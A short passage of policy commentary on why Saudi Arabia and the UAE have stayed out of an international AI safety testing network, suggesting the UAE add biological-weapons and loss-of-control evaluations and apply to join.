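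Saudi Arabia was not on the list that day, but its absence means little because most countries were also missing and the call remains open. Low priority still seems the better explanation for why the kingdom has kept its distance from testing since 2024, because SDAIA has focused on governance rules while keeping its place on the scientific panel.

The UAE's signature is too recent to explain why it stayed out of the network in earlier years. But the call is for countries in every region to have access to "trusted evaluation", and the Emirati government could start by having its own lab add tests for biological weapons and loss of control. It could also apply to join the network. If the members refused, that would be the first direct evidence of exclusion since the network began.
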